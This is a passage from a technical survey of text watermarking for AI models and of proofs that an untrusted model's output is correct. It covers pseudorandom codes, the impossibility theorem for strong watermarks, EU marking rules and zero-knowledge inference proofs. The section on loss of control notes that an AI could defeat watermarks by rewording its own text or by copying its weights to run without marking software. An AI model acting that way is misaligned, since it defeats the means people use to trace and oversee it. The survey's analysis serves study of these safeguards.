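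One simple scheme comes close to meeting these requirements. The model writes a whole response, applies a keyed pseudorandom function to it, and starts again unless the result begins with ten zero bits. If responses never repeat, an observer without the key cannot detect the selection, because it looks random. But the model has to write about 1,000 responses for each one it delivers, and about one unmarked text in 1,000 passes the test by chance.

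The full construction first writes each token as a string of about 17 bits. For each bit, the software calculates a pseudorandom number $u$ between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if $u \le p$, where $p$ is the model's probability that the bit is 1. The detector adds $\ln(1/u)$ for every 1 and $\ln(1/(1-u))$ for every 0. Unmarked text again averages 1 per bit, while marked text averages $1 + \ln 2 \cdot H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the choice. For a fair coin toss, this is 1.69, compared with 1.5 under Aaronson's rule.

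To avoid repetition, every response needs its own starting value, or seed, for the pseudorandom function. The detector needs the seed too, but the model can't simply print it in the text. Christ and colleagues let the model write the beginning of each response with true randomness and use that beginning as the seed. The software tracks the probability of the text so far. Once it falls to one in $2^\lambda$ or lower, the software stops using true randomness and starts embedding the watermark. The detector has no record of where this happened, so it tries every possible beginning.

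An observer could notice the watermark only if two responses had the same beginning. With $\lambda = 128$, the probability that a new response repeats any of a billion earlier beginnings is about 3 in $10^{30}$. The scheme assumes only that one-way functions exist, since pseudorandom functions can be built from them.

### The entropy limit

For a response of $L$ bits, Christ and colleagues prove that the detector works if the response has an "empirical entropy" of at least

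$$\frac{4}{\ln 2}\,\lambda\sqrt{L}.$$

The empirical entropy of a response is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model would give it, so a response that comes up once in 1,024 times has 10 bits. This differs from the model's average entropy. A model that answers "Yes" 99% of the time and otherwise writes 10,000 random bits has an average entropy of over 100 bits, but 99 out of 100 of its answers are too predictable to carry a watermark.

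The guarantee requires a great deal of text. With $\lambda = 128$, even if every bit were a fair coin toss, the response would need about 546,000 bits, or 32,000 tokens. Real text has much less entropy per bit, so it would have to be longer still. Much of this length comes from a very cautious threshold, 128 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. A developer who accepted ten, as in the example of Aaronson's rule, would need far less text.

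No scheme can avoid the limit altogether. If a response has at most $t$ bits of empirical entropy, the model gives it at least once in $2^t$ tries on average. An observer can ask the same question many times, measure how often each such response appears, and notice if the watermark has changed the frequencies. Christ and colleagues prove that any sound watermark that marks such responses is detectable with a number of queries that grows exponentially with $t$. A patient observer could make enough queries for 10 bits, but not for 128.

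They also prove that an observer with unlimited computing time can always detect a useful watermark by collecting enough responses and trying every key, since each new response reveals a little more about the key. Such a watermark therefore cannot have the statistical undetectability of the 2026 backdoor if the observer can ask unlimited questions.

### Codes that look random

All of these detectors except the one by Kuditipudi and colleagues need stretches of unedited text. Christ and Gunn set out to make an undetectable watermark that also survives scattered edits. Engineers already use error-correcting codes, which add structure to a message so that the receiver can repair mistakes caused by noisy transmission. But an observer trying to detect a watermark would look for that kind of structure.

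Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes, whose codewords look random to any efficient observer without the decoding key. Someone with the key can recognise a codeword even if it contains errors, and will almost never mistake a fixed string unrelated to the key for a codeword. A watermark needs only one message, "this text is marked", but the code encodes it as a new random-looking string each time.

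The model uses a codeword in place of its random bits. Suppose it should write a 1 with probability 0.3. If the next bit of the codeword is 0, it writes 0, and if that bit is 1, it writes 1 with probability 0.6. On average, it still writes a 1 with probability 0.3, and its output matches the codeword 80% of the time. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, the output always matches, and when one of them has a probability of 99%, it matches only 51% of the time. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword. Edits add more noise, and the detector runs the decoder on the text.

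Earlier watermarks correspond to a weak code of this kind, in which a pseudorandom function computes each bit from the $\ell$ bits before it. One wrong bit spoils the next $\ell$ checks, so the code works only if errors are much rarer than one in $\ell$. A smaller $\ell$ tolerates more errors, but repetitions appear after roughly $2^{\ell/2}$ codewords, which is only about 1,000 when $\ell = 20$.

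The new codes use a problem called learning parity with noise, or LPN, which resembles LWE with all arithmetic modulo 2. The solver sees many sums of secret bits, each recorded only as odd or even, and some of the records are wrong. In matrix form, a codeword is

$$x = Gs \oplus e,$$

where $G$ is a matrix of bits, $s$ is a new random secret, $e$ contains the occasional errors and $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2. According to the LPN assumption, $x$ looks random even to someone who knows $G$. But if $G$ is completely random, the detector can't recognise $x$ either.

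Christ and Gunn therefore build $G$ around a hidden set of parity checks. Each check is a small group of positions in the codeword, and without errors the bits in each group always add up to an even number. The detector uses the secret list of groups to count how many have an even sum. In an unrelated string, about half do. In a codeword with a tenth of its bits wrong and ten positions in each group, about 55% do. With 10,000 checks, that is about 5,540 even sums, more than ten standard deviations above the 5,000 expected in an unrelated string.

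Christ and Gunn make the size of each group proportional to the logarithm of the codeword's length $n$. If the size stayed fixed as the codewords grew, an observer could find the groups in polynomial time by trying all possible ones. With logarithmic size, that search takes more than polynomial time, though not by a wide margin. The size can't grow too fast either, because a few errors would then affect almost every group and obscure the signal.

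The string of zeros is also a problem because it passes every parity check, whatever the key, and so would always count as marked. Christ and Gunn solve this by adding the same random string to every codeword and having the detector account for it.

### The assumptions behind the codes

The security proof has two versions. The first assumes only LPN, but in a stronger form than usual. Because the secret $s$ has only about $(\log n)^2$ bits, finding a secret of $g$ bits must be hard even for attackers who take around $2^{\sqrt{g}}$ steps, whereas the usual form considers only attackers limited to polynomial time in $g$. The second version needs only polynomial hardness, but adds planted XOR, the assumption that nobody can efficiently tell a random collection of bit strings from one in which the bits in a small hidden group of positions always have an even sum.

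Christ and Gunn acknowledge that planted XOR is not a standard cryptographic assumption. An earlier version of their paper assumed that the problem was hard even with a number of strings proportional to their length, but an anonymous reviewer pointed out a published theorem showing that this is false. Using fewer strings avoids the attack, and the construction based on LPN alone was never affected. Christ and Gunn also fixed a gap in the proof that the detector works on long responses, where errors in one codeword could depend on earlier codewords. The main results survived both corrections.

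Under either version, the code tolerates any fixed error rate below one half if the codewords are long enough. At one half, the text would contain no information about the codeword. The errors must not depend on the secret key, although an editor may choose them after seeing the text.

### Deleted words

Deletions are harder to correct than substitutions because they shift everything that follows. Standard remedies insert markers to restore the alignment, but an observer could see them. Christ and Gunn instead spread each bit of the codeword over a block of random bits. To encode a 1 in a block of five, for example, the software picks at random one of the 16 five-bit strings with more 1s than 0s. The longer string looks random if the codeword does.

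After some bits have been deleted, the detector divides the remaining bits into equal blocks and takes the majority bit in each. The blocks no longer line up exactly with the originals, but if the deletions are random and the blocks are long enough, most of the bits in each block still belong there. The majorities therefore match the original bits more often than not, and the pseudorandom code corrects the errors.

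Christ and Gunn's construction gave the first undetectable watermark to survive a constant rate of random deletions and substitutions. The watermark can still be detected, for instance, after someone asks the model to insert emojis at random places and then deletes them. Surviving random deletions is a weaker guarantee than surviving an editor who chooses deletions to do the most damage. The theorem also requires varied text with few repeated words, and the construction uses longer strings, so the detector needs more text.

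The codes can also carry longer messages, which makes the watermark a form of steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking content. A short pseudorandom code carries a random seed. A pseudorandom string generated from that seed disguises the message, which is encoded with an ordinary error-correcting code.

### Images and more demanding attackers

The same approach works for any program that makes random choices if the detector can roughly reconstruct those choices from the output. Diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise, start from a long list of random Gaussian numbers. The codeword can set the sign of each number, while its size remains truly random. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, reads off the signs and decodes them. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) cites an experimental demonstration with image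 models that used essentially the codes of Christ and Gunn.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* also explains why pseudorandom codes are hard to avoid. When someone asks a watermarked model for random bits, its output must look random if the watermark is undetectable. If the watermark is also robust, the detector must still recognise that output after some errors. The model and its detector then form a pseudorandom code, so a robust, undetectable watermark for such a model needs whatever assumptions these codes need.

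An attacker who can query the detector can change a picture slightly, check whether the detector still recognises it, and so learn about the key. The attacker can then choose errors that depend on the key, which the original theorem does not cover. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* shows that a watermark that resists such attackers requires a code that resists attackers who can query its decoder. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) studies this threat for images.

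Other recent work generalises the codes. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) defines them over a general vocabulary instead of bits, so tokens no longer need to be translated into binary strings. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) includes resistance to adaptive attackers in its definition. It still cites the stronger form of LPN for the existence of the codes.

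### Public weights and public checks

A wrapper around the network offers no protection once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the wrapper. Aaronson asked whether a watermark could be built into the weights, so that nobody could remove it without practically retraining the model. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) addresses models with published weights.

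Another difficulty is that only someone with the secret key can run the detector. If the police ask a company whether its model wrote a threatening letter, they have to trust the answer. The company could publish the key, but people could then use it to edit a text until the watermark disappeared, or to add the watermark to something offensive they had written themselves. Aaronson told Filan in 2023 that he would like a public key for checking the watermark and a private key for inserting it, as with digital signatures, but did not know how to build this.

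Cryptographers soon took up the problem in papers such as *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023). Christ and Gunn's solution has two detectors. The public one identifies which part of a text came from the model, and no efficient forger can make it attribute to the model text it did not write. The secret one still recognises the model's text after edits. A single public detector could not easily both resist forgery and tolerate edits, because deleting one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a detector that ignored the deletion would attribute the new sentence to the model.

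## Whether watermarks survive editing, and who uses them

Christ and Gunn proved that their watermark survives random edits, but a student who wants to hide that an AI wrote her essay won't edit at random. She can reword every sentence or swap one argument for another, and she has no reason to stop until her edits make the essay worse.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Zhang, Edelman, Boaz Barak and three colleagues, distinguishes strong watermarks from weak ones. A watermark is strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without making the response significantly worse. A weak watermark resists only a specified kind of change, such as edits to a limited share of the words. Christ and Gunn's watermark is weak in this sense.

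### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that strong watermarks cannot exist if two assumptions hold.

The first is that the attacker can judge quality. A function $Q(x, y)$ grades each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ from 0 to 1, and the attacker can find out this grade. The attacker only needs to be able to recognise a good response, not write one.

The second is that the attacker can vary a response without spoiling it. Each small random change must have some minimum chance of keeping the grade at least as high. The changes must also "mix", meaning that after enough of them the result barely depends on the starting point.

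The detector has a secret key $k$ and returns 1 if it finds the watermark. An attacker who starts with a watermarked response $y$ succeeds by producing a response $y'$ with

$$\text{Detect}_k(x, y') = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad Q(x, y') \ge Q(x, y).$$

The new response may mean something different from the old one. The student only needs another essay that would get the same grade, not a paraphrase of hers.

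The proof relies on the detector's false-positive rate $\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$, the highest probability, over the random choice of the key, that the detector flags any fixed text. The original response depends on the key, but if the changes mix, the final response is almost independent of it, so the detector flags that response with probability barely above $\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$. If the rate is 1%, the attacker succeeds about 99% of the time. A detector could catch more attackers only by flagging a larger share of all good responses, including those that people wrote themselves.

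The theorem covers watermarks that nobody has invented yet, because the attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works. The attacker can also have much less computing power than the company that runs the model. Zhang and colleagues show that the watermark fails even when the detector has the prompt, which it usually doesn't have in practice.

### Objections to the assumptions

Both assumptions can fail. If a mathematical question has only one correct answer in a prescribed format, nobody can change the answer without spoiling it, but there is also no room for a watermark. Zhang and colleagues argue that a watermark always needs a large set of good responses, of which the key selects a small part, so prompts that allow watermarking should usually allow variation too.

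This makes it plausible that many good responses exist, but not that small changes connect them. Good essays blaming Germany for the First World War and good essays blaming the system of alliances may form separate groups, with incoherent mixtures in between. The theorem also requires the changes to mix within a reasonable number of steps, which the researchers assume for real text but do not prove. For watermarks in word choice, this gap probably matters little, because an essay blaming Germany can be worded in so many ways.

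They also tested the idea on news texts by Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with three watermarks, including one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues and one by Kuditipudi and colleagues. Before the attack, the average scores were 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 standard deviations above those expected for unmarked text. Afterwards they were 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack, on a scale from $-1$ (original strongly preferred) to $+1$ (new version strongly preferred). The averages lay between $-0.07$ and $-0.09$, a slight preference for the originals. However, these averages include only texts on which the attack succeeded, so they don't show how often an attacker would have to choose between a worse text and a detectable one.

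Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, acknowledge that their attack works neither perfectly nor very efficiently. But they expect improvements in models to favour attackers, because more capable models can be used to assess quality more accurately, while their own text is no easier to watermark. A quality assessment can also be a single "yes" or "no", which is too short to carry a watermark.

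One can also accept the theorem and still want watermarks, because many people will never try to remove them. Barak (2023), in *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, says that weak watermarks can keep AI-generated text out of the training data for new models, help trace exact copies, and make cheating or misinformation less convenient.

The case for the first use is the strongest, because most people whose web pages a company collects for training have no interest in deceiving it. The argument that watermarks are inconvenient to remove is weaker, because another language model can rewrite an essay in seconds.

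### Tests on edited text

The amount of signal that survives such a rewrite varies between models. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) presents a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts. After a different language model had paraphrased the marked texts, the detector still recognised 34.9% of those from OLMoE and 57.0% of those from DeepSeek. It flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts paraphrased in the same way.

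The researchers used an automatic measure, on which unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1, to check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate responses to the same prompt scored 0.13 against each other.

Some tests leave out paraphrased unmarked text, which makes their detection rates hard to interpret. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026), GPT-4o-mini paraphrases 500 marked texts of 200 tokens or translates them into German and French. The detector's thresholds give false-positive rates of 1% and 5% on unmarked English text. Unmarked German or French text might score differently, so this test doesn't show how much of it the detector would flag.

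Text may also be rewritten several times before anyone checks it. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tests detection on passages of 300 to 1,500 tokens, paraphrased up to eight times in a row. As in practice, the detector is given one version of the text and no record of how many times it was rewritten.

The most useful figures on a commercial system come from OpenAI, which announced a watermark called textGrain in October 2026. Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil* reports the company's results at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The table's first two rows cover subjects such as psychology. Detection was much worse in mathematics, where the model has fewer ways to phrase an answer. The other rows come from a separate editing test.

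| Text | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | about 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | about 95% |
| 400 tokens, before editing | about 92% |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced | 17% |

A modest number of edits can do a lot of damage to the watermark in Aaronson's scheme because changing one token changes every five-token sequence that contains it. If an editor replaces a random tenth of the tokens, about 59% of the sequences ($0.9^5$) survive unchanged. If the editor replaces a quarter, only about 24% do.

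False positives matter as much to a teacher as misses. Suppose a university checks 10,000 answers of about 400 tokens, of which ChatGPT wrote 1,000. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flags about 90 of the 9,000 honest answers. If the cheating students edited nothing, it also flags about 920 of the ChatGPT answers, so 9% of the accusations are wrong. If they all replaced a quarter of the words, it catches only 170, and about 35% of the accusations are wrong.

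### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI had a prototype of Aaronson's watermark soon after he joined the company in 2022 but never used it in its products. According to Aaronson, one of its worries was that customers would hate it and switch to a competitor's model. In a public statement that BTW Media quotes, a spokesperson instead said that bad actors could get around the watermark and that it might disproportionately affect people who don't speak English. OpenAI also thought the watermark might discourage non-native speakers from using AI as a writing aid.

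Google DeepMind went ahead with SynthID-Text, a method Aaronson considers extremely similar to his own proposal, and published it in *Nature* in 2024. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) reports that Google has used it on text from its Gemini models since 2024. But as of late 2025, people had to apply for access to the detector, and Aaronson complained that Google rarely granted it. This made SynthID of little use to the many fellow professors who had been begging him for a way to tell whether students were cheating.

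### The duty to mark text in the European Union

OpenAI's fear of losing customers made sense while its competitors were free not to watermark. That changed in the European Union on 2 August 2026, when most of Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply. Companies that provide generative AI must now put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video it generates.

An amendment that came into force on 27 July gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

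The details are in a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) reports that the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have recognised it as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't follow the code must show that their own methods meet the law. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic have all signed it, according to The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?*

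In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Reveals What The Watermark Is And How It Can Be Defeated* reports that the company traced the approach to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Two of OpenAI's main competitors had thus taken up his idea before OpenAI adopted any text watermark itself. According to Every, Anthropic says it marks text for users everywhere because it can't reliably limit the change to Europe.

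OpenAI followed on 5 October with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company planned to switch textGrain on for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU only. Developers elsewhere who build on certain OpenAI models can choose to use it, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*.

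At first, only approved researchers and expert organisations can get access to OpenAI's detector. OpenAI says this is partly because the detector is weak on short, mathematical and translated text, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*. Open access would also invite the repeated-query attacks that worry cryptographers. Anthropic said in August that it was working on a detection service for software developers.

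OpenAI also warns that finding the watermark means one of its systems probably generated or processed part of the text, but does not show how much a person contributed. A student who wrote an essay herself and asked ChatGPT to improve the style could end up with a marked text. Failing to find the watermark doesn't mean that a human wrote the text.

### Legal requirements and mathematical guarantees

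The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* calls for marking methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible. These four terms correspond only roughly to the properties defined in the theorems.

Reliability resembles soundness, and the negligible false-positive rate that Christ and colleagues proved is far below 1%. But their detector needs much more text than companies have available. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the code's drafters set a minimum length of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after discussing it with the major providers.

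In Christ and colleagues' scheme, a 200-token response has about 3,400 bits. Even if every bit were a fair coin toss, their entropy bound would allow a security parameter $\lambda$ of only 10. Two responses would then probably share the same random beginning within a few dozen queries, and the watermark would no longer be hidden.

Aaronson's rule needs less text. After 200 choices between two equally likely tokens, marked text scores seven standard deviations above unmarked text. But real text offers fewer choices. OpenAI's 80% detection rate for such passages implies a gap of only about three standard deviations, if the scores follow a bell curve.

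Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, told the news site Euractiv that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Schemes that leave the probability of each response unchanged don't reduce the quality of a single short answer either, but their watermarks are harder to detect in short texts.

The proofs of robustness cover scattered edits, so a watermark may survive if someone changes only a few words before publishing. They don't cover translation or thorough paraphrasing, and the impossibility theorem suggests that no scheme can withstand every rewrite that preserves quality. The law's demands therefore depend heavily on the phrase "as far as technically feasible". According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commission has not identified any single technique that meets the Act's standards and expects companies to combine several, such as watermarks and metadata.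 Combining them helps less for text than for images, because copying a paragraph out of a file leaves the metadata behind.

The theorems describe one developer with one key and don't address interoperability. A newspaper that receives an anonymous letter may have to check it against every company's watermark. If it uses 20 independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one flags a letter written by a person is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

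The Commission's final guidance exempts AI-generated translations, source code, short outputs and machine-to-machine outputs from the duty, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. Short outputs and code are hard to watermark anyway, because short outputs offer few choices and code often has to take one particular form. The exception for translations creates a gap, because a program can translate a marked essay into another language and lawfully deliver it without a mark.

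### Marking the ideas

Defining the watermark of ideas that Aaronson hopes for would require a function that gives the same value to a text, its paraphrases and its translations, but different values to texts with different ideas. A model could then use its key to choose among ideas as it now chooses among tokens. Semantic embeddings approximate such a function by placing texts with similar meanings close together, but they don't guarantee that a translation gets exactly the same value as the original.

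Even with a perfect function, the model would have much less room for a signal, because a 500-word essay involves hundreds of word choices but perhaps only a dozen choices of ideas. If each choice of idea were an even one between two possibilities, one unrelated essay in $2^{12}$, or 4,096, would match the key perfectly by chance. The detector would also miss any essay in which the student had changed a few ideas, unless it accepted imperfect matches, which would produce more false positives.

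The impossibility theorem applies to watermarks of this kind too, because it allows the attacker to change the ideas as long as the grade stays the same. Someone who needs to keep a particular message, such as a propagandist, would find such a watermark harder to remove. But the propagandist probably specified that message in the prompt, so the model could mark only the examples and arguments around it.

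### Relevance to the loss of control over AI

Some of Aaronson's alignment colleagues have told him that they want to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity and don't care about stopping students from using ChatGPT for term papers. He replies that watermarking raises the deep and general question of whether, and in what senses, developers can "stamp" an AI so that people can always recognise its outputs.

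Whether watermarks survive editing matters for the control of AI, but the known results are discouraging if the AI itself tries to avoid recognition. The attacker in the impossibility theorem can be weaker than the model that wrote the text, and an AI system good enough to write the text should also be able to judge and vary it. With the schemes now in use, the system might not have to remove the watermark at all, because it could copy its weights to another computer and run there without the watermarking software.

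Many harmful actions also leave little room for a watermark. An AI agent that operates computers does much of its work through commands, code and messages to other machines, which often have to take an exact form. The EU also exempts code and messages between machines from marking. A watermark would help more if an AI system caused harm without trying to hide its identity. Investigators who found long texts by an unknown agent could then ask each developer to check them for its watermark, and learn whose model was responsible.

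## Proofs that an untrusted model's output is correct

A watermark can help show which model wrote a text, but not whether the text is correct. Users often can't check this by redoing the work, because the model has far more computing power. In the example of the two balls, the verifier caught a lying prover by asking questions whose answers the prover could only guess. Verifiers can check calculations in the same way.

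### Checking a product without multiplying

Suppose a cloud company multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ for a customer and returns a matrix $C$. Recalculating $AB$ by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster test. The customer picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and checks whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

This takes only three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or about $3n^2$ steps. If $C$ is correct, the two sides always agree. Now suppose the company returns a matrix with one wrong entry:

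$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 51 should be 50. With $r = (0, 1)$, the left side is $(22, 50)$ and the right side is $(22, 51)$, so the customer notices the error. With $r = (1, 0)$, both sides are $(19, 43)$, so the customer misses the error.

A wrong $C$ passes each check at most half the time. Let $D = AB - C$, and suppose its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is not zero. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ is then $D_{ij}r_j$ plus a sum that doesn't depend on $r_j$, so at most one of the two values of $r_j$ can make the total zero. A wrong $C$ therefore has less than one chance in a million of passing twenty checks with independent vectors. For $n = 10{,}000$, the twenty checks take about 6 billion steps, while recalculating the product takes a trillion multiplications. The customer must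 keep $r$ secret until receiving $C$, or the company could make up a wrong matrix that passes.

Vaikuntanathan notes that matrix multiplication takes up a significant fraction of the computing time in both training and running neural networks. A layer might multiply a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix of weights by a matrix with one column for each of 512 tokens. That takes about 8.6 billion multiplications, while one check takes about 21 million steps, some 400 times fewer. One check is enough if the customer works modulo a large prime $p$ and picks each entry of $r$ at random from all $p$ values, because a wrong product then passes with probability at most $1/p$. The customer can recalculate the remaining steps of the layer, such as ReLU, with little computation.

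However, the customer needs the weights for this test, and most companies with a valuable model keep them secret.

### Proofs that hide the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets the company keep its model's weights secret. The company first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and produce that answer. In *NanoZK* (2026), the input stays secret too. The verifier sees the output, the commitments and the proof, and checks that the weight commitment matches the one announced for the model. A hospital could use such a system to prove to an insurer that an agreed model had assessed a patient, without handing over the patient's record.

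Many of these systems extend the idea behind Freivalds' test. They translate the calculation into equations between polynomials and check each equation at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a false equation almost never passes if the verifier picks from $2^{61}$ points.

The company can't run an interactive proof with every customer. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) mentions the usual solution, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The company hashes its own messages and uses the result as the verifier's random question. It can't choose the question, because changing a message also changes the hash. The proof becomes a file that anyone can check, but its soundness now depends on a hardness assumption.

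Matrix products no longer take the most time to prove. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof for a model with one to two billion parameters takes 41 to 59 seconds, and the large products with the weights account for 4 to 6 of those seconds. More than half of the total is spent on softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax uses exponentials, which are hard to express as polynomial equations.

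The table gives recent proving times for one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured the times for the GPT-2 models, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the time for Llama-2-7B with zkLLM, an older system.

| Model | Parameters | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.12 billion | 104 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
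| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 billion | 526 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Four models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1–2 billion | 41–59 s | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Largest model in the test | 13 billion | 131 s | *zkLLMPoT* |

Only times from the same source are comparable, because the GPT-2 models processed 16 tokens on ordinary processors, while the models in *zkLLMPoT* processed 512. In *zkLLMPoT*, one model had 104 times as many parameters as another but took only 8.3 times as long.

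*DiFR* (2025) repeats a much higher estimate for long answers. Proving a 2,000-token answer from Llama-2-13B would take about 18 days, assuming a separate 803-second proof for every token. A company could instead prove a single pass over the finished text, which calculates the probabilities at every position, and then prove that it drew the tokens correctly. A minute or two of proving per answer would still be far too slow for a chatbot, but might be acceptable for occasional audits.

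Customers who accept a weaker guarantee can check the output much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the company commits to every intermediate value and reveals only those along randomly chosen paths through the network. The customer's check takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for a zkLLM proof, and the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds. But the company must reveal some of its weights. Each path also covers only a small part of the calculation, so a company that cheated in just a few places could go undetected.

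### What a proof of training adds

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the company commits to its data and proves that an agreed training procedure, run on that data, produced the committed weights. The proof reveals neither the data nor the weights.

Proving a whole training run takes far more computation than proving one answer. *zkLLMPoT* is a system for proofs of training, but its published times cover a forward pass on a 512-token challenge. At 50 seconds for every 512 tokens, proving the forward passes for a trillion tokens of training data would take about 3,000 years without parallel machines. A proof of the whole run would also have to cover every adjustment of the weights.

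Even a complete proof would not show that the model is safe. If Snoogle commits to a backdoored loan classifier, it can prove that the classifier produced each decision, including the decisions Snoogle sold. A proof that the model was trained as claimed doesn't rule out a backdoor either, unless it also covers the random numbers used in training.

Proofs of inference are more useful when combined with testing. An auditor can test a model and publish the results with the commitment, and customers can then verify that the company is running the tested model and not a cheaper one. However, the proofs don't make the tests any better at finding rare failures.

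### Proving that a model is good

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out that a company can run the promised training correctly and still produce a poor model, for instance because its data were skewed. They therefore look for a proof of the model's quality, regardless of how the company trained it.

In the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who asks a million dollars for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can check the accuracy to within roughly 2.5 percentage points using about 1,000 labelled examples. But this doesn't show whether the price is reasonable, because the remaining errors may be unavoidable or a much better model may exist.

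The definition compares the model with the best one in some class $\mathcal{H}$. If $L_D(h)$ is the probability that model $h$ is wrong on data from a distribution $D$, the buyer wants a model with

$$L_D(h) \le \min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} L_D(f) + \varepsilon.$$

An honest seller must convince the buyer with high probability. Even with unlimited computing power, a dishonest seller must almost always fail to sell a model that misses this target. The seller and the buyer can both draw labelled examples from $D$, but the buyer should need far fewer than training a model would require.

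If the buyer knows that $\mathcal{H}$ contains a perfect model, they only need to measure the error of the seller's model, however complicated the class is. Otherwise, the seller has to prove that every model in the class makes many mistakes.

For simple classes the seller can do this with a short certificate. Suppose the bank considers only rules that approve everyone above some income. The seller points out that 10% of all applicants earn less than €30,000 and would repay, while another 10% earn more than €50,000 and would default. A rule either rejects everyone in the low-income group or has a cut-off below €30,000, in which case it approves everyone in the high-income group. Either way, it gets at least 10% of applicants wrong. The bank can check the two percentages with a modest sample.

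With $d$ cut-offs, such as one for each of $d$ regions, the seller sends $d$ such certificates. Checking them one at a time would take at least $d$ examples, so Goldwasser and her co-authors let the buyer test the whole list of claimed percentages at once. Testing whether a distribution over $k$ possibilities matches a stated one takes only about $\sqrt{k}$ samples, because the tester can count how often samples repeat. Similarly, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two of them share one of 365 birthdays. For $d = 10{,}000$, the buyer needs on the order of 100 examples, while training a model takes on the order of 10,000. In the original theorem, the accepted model may have up to twice the lowest possible error, plus $\varepsilon$.

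Mutreja and Shafer (2022) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the buyer needs at least about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ random examples for every class with VC dimension $d$, so the saving in examples can't get much larger.

For some classes, checking a model takes almost as many examples as learning one. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class with about $d^2$ possible inputs, in which each model mislabels exactly half of them. The best model is the one whose mistakes fall on the rarest inputs, so the buyer has to know how common the inputs are. Even the square-root test then needs about $d$ examples, roughly as many as learning does.

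The buyer can also use random examples, which are a cheaper kind of data than answers to chosen questions. Some functions are easy to learn by asking for the correct answers on chosen inputs, but hard to learn from random examples, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard. These include sums of a limited number of products, like those the mitigators in *Oblivious Defense* can clean. In the protocol for these functions, the buyer runs the learning algorithm and sends its questions to the seller. Some of them are trick questions, whose answers the buyer already knows from its own random examples. A seller who lied about 10% of the questions would get past 50 trick questions with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

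### Checking an analyst's claims

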